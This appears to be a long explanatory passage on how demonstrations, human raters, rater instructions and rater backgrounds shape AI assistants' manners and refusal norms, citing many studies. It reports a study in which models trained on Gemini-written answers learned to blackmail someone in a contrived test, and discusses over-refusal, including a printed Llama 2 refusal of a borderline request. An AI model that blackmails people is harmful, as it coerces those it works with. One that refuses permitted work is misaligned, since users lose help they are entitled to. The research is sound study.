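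Later training can reduce refusals. *Similar Models Learn Differently*, a 2026 paper, compares two versions of a model, one that finished pretraining on web text and one that finished on safety text. After training on demonstrations, the web version refused slightly more often, at 89.5 per cent against 88.2. DPO on a human preference dataset then made both refuse less, and the web version's refusal rate fell by 2.3 percentage points more. Reinforcement learning on number puzzles, where nobody was judging safety or tone, also reduced refusals, again by more in the web version. These gaps are small, but they show that two models can refuse at similar rates after demonstrations and still differ in how well their caution survives later training, because of differences in their pretraining.

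### Copying an earlier assistant

A few demonstrations of caution can change a model's conduct a great deal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, published in 2026, cites work by Bianchi and colleagues in which refusals made up about 5 per cent of the demonstrations. That was often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95 per cent of toxic prompts. Another assistant often writes these demonstrations, which gives it a great deal of influence over the model's conduct.

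Bhatia and colleagues selected WildChat conversations with GPT-3.5 that resembled their contested questions and found that 72.3 per cent were neutral. They examined 500 of the neutral ones and classed 62 per cent as refusals and 38 per cent as balanced discussion. If that sample is typical, about 45 per cent of the selected conversations were refusals.

Much of the 0.38 shift on immigration may be a change in caution rather than opinion. GPT-4o counted an answer as neutral if it avoided taking a stance, so a model could become more "neutral" by learning to decline the question. GPT-3.5's caution presumably came in part from OpenAI's raters and the instructions they followed. So those raters probably helped shape a model whose answers they never saw, one that Meta pretrained and researchers in Canada tuned.

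However, sets of answers written by OpenAI models can differ in how often they are supportive. In the Alpaca set, 67 per cent of the relevant answers were. The two sets differ in both their questions and the model that answered them, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

Google DeepMind's follow-up separated the two. The team took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's demonstrations and varied which models answered them. One set kept Olmo's original answers, which two other companies' models had written. The others used new answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1. The team then trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set and looked for three oddities of Gemini models: doubting that the year is 2026, blackmailing someone in a contrived test, and expressing distress or frustration when a user repeatedly says the model is wrong.

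Blackmail and doubts about the date persisted when Gemini had written the answers, but not when the answers were Olmo's originals or came from the other two models. Students matched their teachers only roughly, doubting the date less often and blackmailing more often. The team concluded that the answers were the main cause, but that students don't simply inherit their teachers' behavior.

Answers to 734 of the 10,000 prompts mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed the student's doubts about the date, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. Likewise, the tendency to blackmail disappeared when the answers to 540 role-play prompts were replaced, but hardly changed when those prompts were dropped. The remaining answers apparently carried enough of the teacher's character, or enough mild versions of the habit, for the student to learn it anyway.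 If manners work the same way, a developer can't expect to stop an assistant from apologising too much by deleting the apologetic demonstrations. It would do better to have a person or another model rewrite them.

Frustration, the closest of the three to manners, followed a different pattern. The choice of teacher hardly affected it, but changing the prompts reduced it. The starting model mattered too, since an Olmo base model expressed much less frustration than a Gemini base model after training on the same Olmo data. The team suggests that Olmo's prompts may rarely show how an assistant should react to being told repeatedly that it is wrong, in which case the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. Demonstrations can only set a norm for situations they cover or ones the model treats as similar.

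Developers can also try to change a teacher model's habits before copying them. In *When Safety Becomes an Outlier*, also from 2026, researchers used the tuned version of Llama 3 8B to write safety demonstrations for its own base model. They told it to analyse how and why each request was harmful, and its answers were more varied than the usual stock refusals. But they warn that a tuned model may fall back on the refusals it learned earlier. The policy in such data comes from a sentence the researchers wrote, while much of the phrasing comes from Meta's earlier post-training.

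### Tuning in opposite directions

Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) found in *Whose Norms?* that post-training does not always push models the same way, so it matters more who carries it out. They tested whether models recommend following local custom or a person's own wishes when the two conflict, using scenarios that cover as many as 149 countries. In one scenario, guests in India are expected to wait for the host before eating, but a guest would rather start while the food is hot.

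In a comparison of the base and tuned versions of several open models, tuning moved Llama strongly towards personal preference and Qwen mildly in the same direction. It moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards custom, Mistral most of all. The tuned Mistral model chose the preference less than 1 per cent of the time, and usually chose custom even when both people in the scenario preferred to ignore it. The tuned Llama model chose the preference 34 or 45 per cent of the time, depending on which of two collections the scenarios came from.

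Some of this movement could be an artefact of base models' tendency to pick the first option in a multiple-choice question. If the options are shuffled, such a model would appear to favour the preference about half the time, so a tuned model that reliably favoured custom would seem to have moved a long way. This could exaggerate the shifts in Mistral and DeepSeek. It is a poor explanation for Qwen, which moved toward the preference with tuning but still sided with it at most about a fifth of the time.

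Borah and colleagues looked for an explanation in the developers' descriptions of their models. Meta says it tuned Llama to align with human preferences for helpfulness and safety. A model that learns this kind of helpfulness may try to accommodate the guest's wish to eat. Mistral presents its tuned model mainly to show that the base model is easy to fine-tune. The researchers call this evidence correlational because the descriptions don't include the full training data or the criteria for judging answers.

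Probably no one at Meta or Mistral wrote a guideline about when to start eating in India. If the explanation is right, the models acquired opposite leanings as a by-product of decisions about helpfulness, instruction-following and training data, much as Llama became evasive about immigration because it was trained on conversations collected from GPT-3.5. A developer can therefore give a model a social norm without knowing it. Telling the finished models to balance custom against preference didn't remove these leanings, although it raised DeepSeek's rate of siding with the preference by about 8 percentage points and changed the other models' rates by about 1 point.

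Like any comparison of base and tuned models, this one can't show whether demonstrations or preference data caused the divergence. For most of these models, only the developer could find out. But OLMo's training data is public, so anyone with enough computing power could retrain it with different demonstrations, or without UltraFeedback-style preference data, and see how its advice to the hungry guest changes.

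## Do raters apply their own norms or the developer's instructions?

Raters who compare two answers are influenced by their own habits and by what their employer has told them a good answer looks like. How much each counts depends on how the developer chose the raters and what the instructions said. Three projects from 2022 and 2023 documented both the selection and the instructions in some detail. Developers have changed their methods since, but these projects show what raters did when chat assistants were taking their present form.

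### Choosing the raters

OpenAI hired its raters for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, which supplies data workers. Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked several answers to the same prompt. OpenAI compared their flags and rankings with its researchers' own, and the rough pass mark for each was 75 per cent agreement. Researchers also marked candidates' written answers to delicate prompts, with a rough pass mark of 6 out of 7, and asked for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers then used their judgement to make the final choice.

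OpenAI couldn't legally hire people by demographic group, but testing whether candidates agree with its researchers can change the make-up of the pool even if nobody asks where they come from. Suppose half the candidates come from a place where people agree with the researchers 80 per cent of the time, and half from a place where they agree 65 per cent of the time. If candidates must agree on at least 15 of 20 comparisons to pass, about 80 per cent of the first group will pass and about 25 per cent of the second. The first group will then make up 77 per cent of the pool.

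Of the 19 OpenAI raters who answered a survey, 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American, and the rest came from seven other countries. Three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. OpenAI evidently found people in many countries who could often reproduce its researchers' rankings. The test can't show whether the raters shared the researchers' taste or were good at guessing it.

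The screening doesn't seem to have made the raters unusually likely to agree with each other. OpenAI hired a second group from the same suppliers without the screening test, to see whether people who had no part in the training would also like the model's answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that these unscreened raters agreed with each other 77 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the screened ones.

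Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They began with experienced US-based workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and found that roughly 20 people were producing about 80 per cent of the data. They read these people's conversations with the model and kept the workers who wrote well and varied their subjects. They didn't check whether the workers preferred the same answers as the researchers. When they later compared the two groups on about 320 examples, researchers and workers agreed about 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

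Bai and colleagues hoped the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for the lack of checking, but after adding workers from Upwork they ended with a regular team of only around 30. Of the 28 regular workers who described themselves in a survey, 68 per cent were white and none was older than 54.

The reward model that Bai and colleagues trained on the workers' choices agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers themselves did. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample of examples was poor, but averaging could also produce this result. If workers as a group tend to prefer the politer answer, but each often departs from that preference for their own reasons, the reward model learns the shared preference and little of the individual variation. The norms most likely to survive are then the ones that many raters share, and researchers may well share those too.

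Meta's selection of raters for the chat version of Llama 2 was the strictest of the three. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes four tests. The first covered grammar, reading and writing style. In the second, candidates had to match Meta's criteria on 80 per cent of 42 questions, many of them about sensitive topics. In the third, they graded and ranked answers that Meta's own team had already judged, and passed if they agreed on more than 26 of 31. In the fourth, they wrote their own answers, which Meta marked. Content managers then reviewed the successful candidates' work, and edited it or sent it back with comments if it broke the guidelines.

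OpenAI and Anthropic both surveyed their raters anonymously, so the researchers could not match a rater's choices to their nationality or age. The surveys describe the rater pools as a whole, but nobody can use them to tell whether Bangladeshi and American raters judged a blunt reply differently.

### What the instructions asked for

OpenAI told its raters that a helpful answer uses clear language, answers the question the user meant to ask, doesn't ramble, and doesn't assume that "football" means the American game. A harmless answer treats people with kindness and respect and gives no bad real-world advice. OpenAI had raters put helpfulness to the user first when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models. The same team did both jobs, so OpenAI relied on them to switch norms when asked.

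Bai and colleagues say that they mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". This was true of the basic task, but workers also received a page of expanded instructions, under which the assistant should always be polite and friendly, and politely refuse anything highly inappropriate. A helpful reply to someone describing a difficult personal situation might show empathy, while a reply to a practical question should be concise, without chatter. On important or sensitive questions, the assistant should be even humbler and encourage the user to seek expert advice. In an example about a new dog and a resident cat, Anthropic told workers that the best reply was a "great response". That reply ended by suggesting a vet, a breeder or an animal trainer if serious problems arose.

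So a project known for giving raters little instruction had written norms for both manners and professional caution. This affects how to read the cake experiment, in which models put more weight on kindness after training on the project's HH-RLHF dataset. The workers may have valued kindness themselves, or they may have followed a page that told them to reward politeness and empathy. They had to click a link to reach that page, so some may never have read it.

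Meta was more directive. It told people who wrote demonstrations to put harmlessness above being informative or helpful whenever a prompt could lead to a problematic answer. It also told them not to write anything that promoted crime, dangerous behaviour, abuse or sexually explicit content.

An example in Meta's paper shows how much these differences matter. A user asks the assistant to "roast" him (insult him for fun), brutally and with a lot of swearing. The case is borderline because he is the only person insulted and he asked for it. In the printed answer, the assistant apologises, refuses, says that vulgar language and deliberately hurting people are never acceptable, and recommends constructive feedback instead. Suppose raters on each project had to choose between that refusal and the rude roast he asked for.

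| Instructions | The rule that applies | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for training data | Helpfulness to the user comes first | The roast |
| OpenAI, for final evaluation | Harmlessness comes first, unless the other answer is much more helpful, only slightly more harmful and the stakes are low | Depends on whether the rater thinks a requested insult does harm |
| Anthropic, helpfulness task | Choose the more helpful answer, but the assistant should always be polite and friendly | Depends on the rater |
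| Anthropic, "red-team" task, in which workers try to provoke bad behaviour | Choose the more harmful answer | The roast, which then counts as the worse answer |
| Meta | Harmlessness comes first, and abusive language is forbidden | The refusal |

Only Meta's answer is on record, and the other rows are inferences from the rules. If those inferences are right, a rater who swears with her friends and one who never swears would make the same choice under three of these sets of instructions, but could easily disagree under the other two. Raters' own norms matter most where the instructions conflict or don't cover the case. For the man with the tight chest, raters of any background would have had a reason to choose the reply that sends him for help, because OpenAI's evaluation rules treat medical advice as a high-stakes domain and Anthropic's call for referral to experts.

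Raters may not always follow the developer's instructions. OpenAI's raters agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time, which leaves room for considerable personal judgement, carelessness, or ties between equally good answers. None of the three projects ran the crossed experiment that would separate the effect of the instructions from that of the raters' own habits.

### What a rating is for

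Whether a rater's own norms ought to count depends on why the developer asked her. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three reasons. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

A rater can serve as an extension of the developer's judgment. The developer has opinions about what a good answer is but no time to judge every case, so the rater judges on its behalf. In this role, a rater who disagrees with the developer has made a mistake, and the developer can overrule her.

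A rater may also disagree with the developer because she has evidence the developer lacks. Her disagreement is then a reason for the developer to reconsider. The evidence may concern a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or a community's views, such as whether people would find a joke offensive.

The third is authority. The rater's judgment counts because of whom she represents, as a juror's does, and the developer should follow the panel's decision even if it thinks the panel is wrong.

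| Why the developer asks | Whom to choose | What disagreement among raters means | The rater's culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Error | Screen it out |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Mostly error | Relevant if it brings knowledge that others lack |
| Evidence about a community's views | A cross-section of the community, or people who know it well | Information to keep | The thing to measure |
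| Authority | A random, representative sample | A real difference, to settle by a fair rule | Should count, because the panel stands for the public |

Under extension, OpenAI's 75 per cent rule makes sense. Under authority, or as a way of learning what a community thinks, the rule would defeat the purpose of collecting ratings by removing the people whose views differed. The way developers combine ratings can also remove minority views. Suppose 60 of 100 raters want criticism of a poem softened and 40 want it plain. A reward model trained on all 100 choices learns a modest gap between the scores of the two replies. If the developer records only the majority's choice each time, the minority's norm disappears from the data. Softening then wins every comparison of this kind, and the Bradley-Terry loss keeps pushing the scores apart without limit.

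Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, partly because OpenAI itself says the model is aligned to its researchers' preferences. He classes the Anthropic project as evidence, because Bai and colleagues chose workers for the quality of their thinking and left the criteria open. He adds that neither project kept its workers to one role. OpenAI asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise, which treats them as sources of evidence. Anthropic discussed hard cases with its workers in a Slack channel, which made their judgments less independent. The expanded instructions seem a stronger example of this loss of independence, because a worker who has read that the assistant must always be polite can no longer give independent evidence that people like politeness.

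Coyne calls one result of such mixtures fragmentation. OpenAI told raters to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and a rater could judge that by company policy, her own standards or her community's. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why raters so often disagree. All 19 of the OpenAI raters who answered the survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, which is some evidence against him. But a rater can be sure what her task is and still apply her own idea of kindness without noticing that it is hers. Coyne's argument is conceptual, and he says researchers still need to measure how far instructions change raters' judgements.

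Developers also have a reason to be vague. In what Coyne compares to laundering, a company that says it deferred to its raters can appear to pass them some of the responsibility for what the assistant does, even if it screened them for agreement and wrote the rules.

He recommends different roles for different norms, and manners can call for more than one. He favours extension for deciding whether an assistant should sound excited or neutral, because there is no correct answer and a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. He favours evidence about the community for deciding whether a tone is culturally appropriate. The reply to the wedding poem involves both. A company may decide that its assistant is warm, but whether "It's weak" is ordinary frankness or an insult depends on where the poet lives, and the company can only learn that from people who live there.

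Questions about professional caution are easier to sort. Whether a tight chest needs urgent attention is a matter of fact, so the developer should ask doctors, and the doctors' manners shouldn't affect the answer. Coyne treats whether an assistant should refuse to take sides on a disputed political question as a matter of authority that calls for a representative panel.

### Raters who contradict themselves

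All of these roles assume that a rater has a view and would give the same one if asked again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is often false. They looked at two datasets in which the same person rated repeated or closely similar items. In PRISM, people score chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms, they rate how harmful a prompt is on a scale from 0 to 100.

One PRISM rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the same exchange, in which a user says "Hello" and the chatbot greets the user and offers to help. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version of much the same request. When the same rater scored two near-identical PRISM items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in about 20 per cent of pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the items were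 identical and the scores still differed that much. They judged that in 25 of them the rater had no real opinion, usually because the exchange was too bland to have an opinion about. In another 14, the rater seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot from whatever stood out.

An assistant's manners show in bland greetings such as "Hi there! How can I help you today?" If raters have no stable view of that greeting, their choice between it and a curter one may have very little to do with anyone's norms.

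In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Verdicts can flip easily when panels are small. Suppose nine people judge a prompt, four of them consistent and five erratic. Three of the consistent raters and one of the erratic ones call it harmful, so the verdict is "not harmful" by five votes to four. Without the erratic raters, it is "harmful" by three to one.

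For nearly one prompt in five, the group's apparent norm therefore depended on how the data were cleaned. This doesn't show that the steadier raters were right. Someone who scores almost every prompt at 95 will look consistent whatever she thinks, because the scale leaves her little room to vary. This could explain some of the link between consistency and severity. Dropping inconsistent raters might therefore favour people who find most things harmful, and a model trained on their judgements could refuse more. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model. Their harm scores are also for prompts rather than pairs of replies, and they accept that choices between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer are probably more stable.

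Raters' demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted almost none of their inconsistency, so a developer couldn't have screened it out in advance by selecting raters on those traits. This doesn't fit well with blaming a few lazy or unsuitable people, and it also means that the inconsistency mostly doesn't reflect cultural differences. To show that two groups of raters have different norms, a researcher should first show that the groups differ from each other by more than individual raters differ from themselves.

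Asking raters the same question twice may not reveal that they interpret an instruction differently, because each may answer consistently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, the first will pick a blunt reply to a user's poem and the second a warm one. Their disagreement looks like a difference in norms about criticism, but a clearer instruction might remove it.

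### From raters to written principles

Developers have responded to the cost and unreliability of ratings partly by writing down more of their norms and having a model do the judging. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, kept human judgements of helpfulness but replaced human judgements of harmlessness with a model's. For comparison, it also trained a version on human judgements of both. The helpfulness data came from the same process that Bai and colleagues had used. The assistant therefore probably still learned politeness from human ratings, while its norms for refusing came from written principles and a model's interpretation of them.

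Some of the prompts given to such judges, including several listed in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), closely resemble rater guidelines. One addresses the model as "an expert rater" and asks whether a reply is offensive, helps with something dangerous, or gives sensitive or consequential advice "without modesty or care". The last criterion concerns professional caution. Another prompt gives the model two answers to a question on Reddit, a discussion site, and asks which one readers are more likely to upvote. In Coyne's terms, the first prompt extends the developer's standards, while the second collects evidence about a community's taste.

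Coyne points out that a model applying a principle also mixes its own norms with the developer's instructions, because its sense of "modesty" comes largely from its pretraining text. In a cross-tuning experiment that swapped preference datasets, that influence would appear as an effect of post-training.

People other than the developer can also supply the principles or grading criteria. In Collective Constitutional AI, a representative outside group chooses the principles. Inverse Constitutional AI uses a model to extract principles from choices raters have already made. Experts can also write rubrics, which list the points a good answer should earn, as physicians have done for medical answers. A model then applies the rubric to as many answers as the developer likes. The experts' norms enter through the wording of the rubric, and the model judges whether each reply meets it.

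Some companies, including OpenAI, also publish rules for their models' conduct. These are useful evidence of what a developer intends, but by themselves they don't show which instructions raters or judging models received at each stage of training, how often those raters or models departed from them, or which answers the developer threw out.

The history of InstructGPT shows why those details matter. OpenAI's paper excerpts the instructions for the final evaluation, under which truthfulness and harmlessness usually matter more than helpfulness. The instructions for the training data put helpfulness first. For the assistants people use in 2026, developers hold most of the records that would settle such questions.

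## Do raters from different backgrounds judge an assistant differently?

Because the surveys at OpenAI and Anthropic were anonymous, they can't be used to link raters' backgrounds to their judgements. Several teams have since recorded judgements together with the rater's age, gender, ethnicity, education or country. The groups in their data differ on average, but usually by much less than people within the same group do. Few of these judgements concern manners, and nearly all that do are from the United States.

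### Group averages and individual raters

Suppose 80 raters in each of two countries choose between the blunt reply and the kind reply about the wedding poem. Sixty per cent choose the blunt one in country X and 40 per cent in country Y. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide in about one in a hundred such studies, so the countries probably do differ. But guessing a rater's choice from her country would be right only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

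The gap also looks small when we measure it by agreement. Two raters from the same country make the same choice 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for two raters from different countries.

Now suppose these people judge many such pairs, and both countries have the same two kinds of rater. One kind picks the blunt reply nine times in ten, and the other picks it once in ten. Country X has 50 of the blunt kind and 30 of the gentle kind, and country Y has the reverse, which gives the averages of 60 and 40 per cent. After seeing a few of a rater's choices, you can usually tell which kind she is and then predict her next choice about 90 per cent of the time, whatever her country.

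| Source of the variation in choices | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.01 | 4% |
| Differences between people in the same country | 0.15 | 60% |
| Each person's departures from her own habit | 0.09 | 36% |

When raters score things on a scale, researchers can separate these sources with a model such as

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + g_{k(j)} + b_j + e_{ij}$$

Here y_ij is rater j's score for item i, μ is the overall average, a_i is how high that item tends to score, g is the effect of the rater's group k, b_j is her personal tendency to score high or low, and e_ij is the remainder. Leaving out b_j makes group differences look more certain than they are, because fifty scores from one harsh rater then count as fifty separate pieces of evidence about her group.

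The other common approach compares agreement inside a group with agreement between its members and everyone else. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, divide one by the other:

$$\text{GAI} = \frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement with people outside it}}$$

A group association index (GAI) of 1 means group membership makes no difference. In the poem example it would be 52/48, or 1.08. Prabhakaran and colleagues usually correct agreement for chance, so an agreement score of 0 means no more agreement than random answers and 1 means perfect agreement. To check whether an index could be due to chance, they shuffle the raters' demographic profiles many times and count how often a random group gets a result as extreme.

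### Politeness and offence in the United States

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) comes closest to testing manners. Its dataset, POPQUORN, includes politeness scores from 506 people, sampled to match the US population by sex, age and race. Each person read 50 work emails as if a colleague had sent them and scored each from 1 ("not polite at all") to 5. The emails came from Enron, and other participants had rewritten many of them to sound more polite. A separate group of 262 people scored the offensiveness of Reddit comments in the same way.

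| Average gap in points on the 1–5 scale | Politeness of emails | Offensiveness of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters compared with Asian raters | +0.19 | +0.18 |
| White raters compared with Asian raters | +0.06 | −0.10 |
| Hispanic raters compared with Asian raters | +0.06 | −0.41 |
| Women compared with men | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Graduate degree compared with high school | −0.14 | +0.05 |
| Aged 60–64 compared with 18–25 | +0.25 | +0.31 |

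The Hispanic gap in politeness, and the gender and education gaps in offensiveness, are small enough to be chance.

Rewriting the emails to add thanks, positive words and "please" raised their average politeness score from 2.8 to 3.6. The gap between Black and Asian raters is about a quarter of that increase, and the widest gap in the politeness data, between the youngest raters and those in their early fifties, is under two-fifths of it. Raters from different backgrounds seem to disagree a little about how polite an email is, but rewriting the email changes its score much more.

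Some of the gaps may reflect how people use a rating scale. Black raters gave higher scores than Asian raters for both politeness and offensiveness, which is what we would expect if they were more willing to use the upper end of it. Asking raters to choose between two replies removes this problem, because someone who scores everything high still has to pick one.

Pei and Jurgens's model also accounts for differences between emails but not between individual raters. If stable personal differences made up 10 per cent of the variation left after accounting for the email, the margins of error would be about 2.4 times as wide as reported. The gaps by age and education, and between Black and Asian raters, would probably still be larger than their margins of error, but the gaps between men and women and between White and Asian raters would not.

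### Safety ratings of chatbot conversations

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected safety judgements, which bear on caution, from 104 US raters balanced by age and ethnicity. Each rater judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a Google chatbot into unsafe replies. The team had removed another 19 raters for careless work. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems, and the researchers counted a rater as judging a conversation unsafe if they answered "yes" to any of them.

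Raters' backgrounds can strongly affect how they judge a single conversation. In one example, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when he returned. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), 16 of 23 Black raters (70 per cent) called this unsafe, compared with 9 of 25 White raters (36 per cent). The researchers suggest that the history of racist violence explains the gap. Overall, 61 of the 104 raters called the reply unsafe, but a pool of only the White raters would not have reached a majority for that verdict.

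Such gaps don't amount to a general difference in strictness. Homan and colleagues combined these ratings with a larger set from raters in the United States and India, giving 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. Their model accounted for differences between conversations and between individual raters. Ethnicity alone made no clear difference to how often people called a conversation unsafe, and the evidence for gender alone was weak. Combinations of ethnicity and gender mattered more, with South Asian women more likely than White raters to report a problem and East Asian women less likely. The paper also reports a strong effect of age but describes it in both directions, so it's unclear whether older or younger raters were stricter.

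A model that included only the conversation and the rater explained 58.8 per cent of the variation in scores. Adding ethnicity, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4 per cent. The increase doesn't measure how much background explains, because the term for the individual rater already includes whatever her background contributes, and adding her ethnicity mostly moves variation from that term to ethnicity. A better measure would be how much the individual term shrinks once the model includes background. In the poem example, it would shrink by about 6 per cent (0.01 out of 0.16). Homan and colleagues report that background and phase together explain 28.1 per cent of the variation, but we can learn little about background alone from this figure because phase was associated with the largest differences, partly because the last phase used new conversations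 with more unsafe content.

The agreement index is similarly mixed for the 350 conversations. Neither men, women, nor any age group agreed among themselves significantly more than with others. Among ethnic groups, only Latino raters did, with an index of 1.14. White men had an index of 1.26, largely because they called conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe, but there were only nine of them. Asian women had an index of 0.54, meaning they agreed with raters outside the group more than with each other. A developer who hired a few Asian women to represent the group would be assuming a shared view that these raters didn't have.

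Professional background made a large difference. Aroyo and colleagues compared the raters' majority verdicts with those of Google's trust and safety experts, who write rater guidelines. The two disagreed on 34 per cent of the conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" in 30 per cent, and the reverse happened in only 4 per cent. The experts may have recognised harms that ordinary raters missed, or their job may have made them more cautious than the public. Either way, a model trained on the experts' verdicts would learn a stricter norm than one trained on the crowd's.

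### Raters in many countries

Prabhakaran and colleagues also applied their index to about 4,300 people in 21 countries who rated how offensive social media comments were. Region mattered more here than ethnicity did in the chatbot ratings. In six of the eight regions, raters agreed with each other significantly more than with outsiders, and the index was highest, at 1.36, in sub-Saharan Africa. In the other two, the Indian cultural sphere and the group of China and culturally related countries, raters agreed with outsiders about as much as with each other.

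But a ratio can make a small difference look large. The sub-Saharan index comes from dividing a chance-corrected agreement of 0.142 by one of 0.104. Both are close to zero, so two people from the same region disagreed about offence almost as often as two people from different regions. For comparison, the American raters who scored emails for politeness had an agreement of 0.43, though on different materials.

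For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, who talked to 21 language models about subjects of their own choosing in late 2023. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Participants had no guidelines about what a good reply was, so their scores should reflect their own norms more directly than the scores of raters whom a developer has instructed.

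Background affected what people talked about. The researchers sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted each one. About 11 per cent of these associations were statistically significant, compared with the 1 per cent expected by chance. Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region. Since developers often train on prompts from their own users, those users' backgrounds can influence an assistant even if the same people judge all the answers.

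Model preferences also differed by region. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. But rankings from random samples of 100 people varied a lot, so some of these shifts may be noise. A few features of style, such as length, refusals and a closing question, explained only 6 per cent of the variation in scores.

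Group averages can hide losses for a minority. Kirk and colleagues simulated using 100 people's ratings to choose one model for the whole United States. When all 100 were white, the chosen model tended to suit the whole population slightly better than when the 100 were a representative sample, but it suited non-white people worse.

The biggest limitation for studying manners is that the researchers told the models to reply in 50 words or fewer, so that length wouldn't sway the scores. That leaves little room to thank someone, praise a line of their poem and then soften a criticism.

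*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) measured how much people's values vary within countries, using a much larger survey of 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests in translation and picked one of four replies to each. One reply was a language model's default answer. The researchers had prepared the other three to take opposite positions on a dimension of values, or a balance between them. For example, a grieving user might receive comfort that refers to faith or comfort that doesn't.

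Scores varied widely within every country, with most people near the balanced position and a substantial number towards each extreme. Some of that variation is probably chance. If the requests were divided equally between the two main dimensions, each score is based on about seven choices, and random choices alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even so, a person's country is clearly a poor guide to what they want from a chatbot.

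Zhang and colleagues also found that the replies raters are shown can hide differences between them. They tested 21 language models on the same requests in English, and all of them leaned towards secular values and self-expression. In 60 to 80 per cent of cases, none of a model's four replies leaned towards tradition, or none leaned towards security. A religious rater and a secular rater who see four secular replies can't record their disagreement. Raters who disagree about manners would have the same problem if, for example, every reply opened with thanks.

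Culture can also matter less than how well a text suits its purpose. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), readers from several language regions saw a summary of a story and chose between two morals. The morals varied in whether they were written for that story and whether the writer came from the reader's own culture. Both affected readers' choices, but fit with the story mattered more. Readers also consistently preferred morals written by language models to those written by people. A polished, fairly neutral style may therefore appeal to readers in many places, though a moral is much less personal than a verdict on someone's poem.

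### Why background predicts so little about one person

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a rater's background helps predict their ratings. They combined five sets of ratings from 2,614 Americans, including the politeness, offensiveness and chatbot safety ratings described above. They trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, designed like a typical reward model, to predict the score a given person gave a given text. One version received only the text, another also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, and a third received the text and an identifying number for the rater.

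On new texts judged by raters the model had already seen, demographic details improved its predictions somewhat, and the rater's identifying number improved them far more. Adding demographic details to the number didn't help further. For raters the model had never seen, demographic details barely improved predictions made from the text alone.

Among familiar raters, the demographic details improved predictions most for people with a combination of details that nobody else in the test shared, and hardly at all for people with common combinations. The model seems to have used a description like "a Hispanic woman of 40 to 44 with a college degree" to identify one person whose habits it had learned, rather than learning how such women tend to rate.

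This is strong evidence against predicting a person's judgement from their demographic group, but it's compatible with the group differences that Pei and Jurgens found. Orlikowski and colleagues counted a prediction as right only if it matched the exact category a rater had chosen. A real gap of 0.2 between groups' expected scores would seldom change which whole number is most likely, so it would barely show up in their results. Their raters were also all American, so the result may not hold between countries. They also cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographic details improved predictions more than raters' ID numbers did.

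A difference between groups of raters can matter to a developer even when it is little help in predicting one rater's choices, because a reward model learns from the whole pool. In the poem example, a reward model trained on country X's choices would score the blunt reply log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, above the kind one. A model trained on country Y's choices would score it the same amount below, even though a rater's country explains only 4 per cent of the variation in choices.

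### Directness, deference and taboo topics

The evidence for cultural differences is strongest for taboo and sensitive subjects. Regions differ somewhat in what they find offensive, Black and White Americans disagreed sharply about the lynching reply, and people's willingness to raise abortion varied by region. These differences are most likely to affect norms about refusals and warnings, because those depend on what people consider dangerous or off limits. But a low rate of questions about abortion could mean that people find the subject either taboo or uncontroversial, and the data don't show which.

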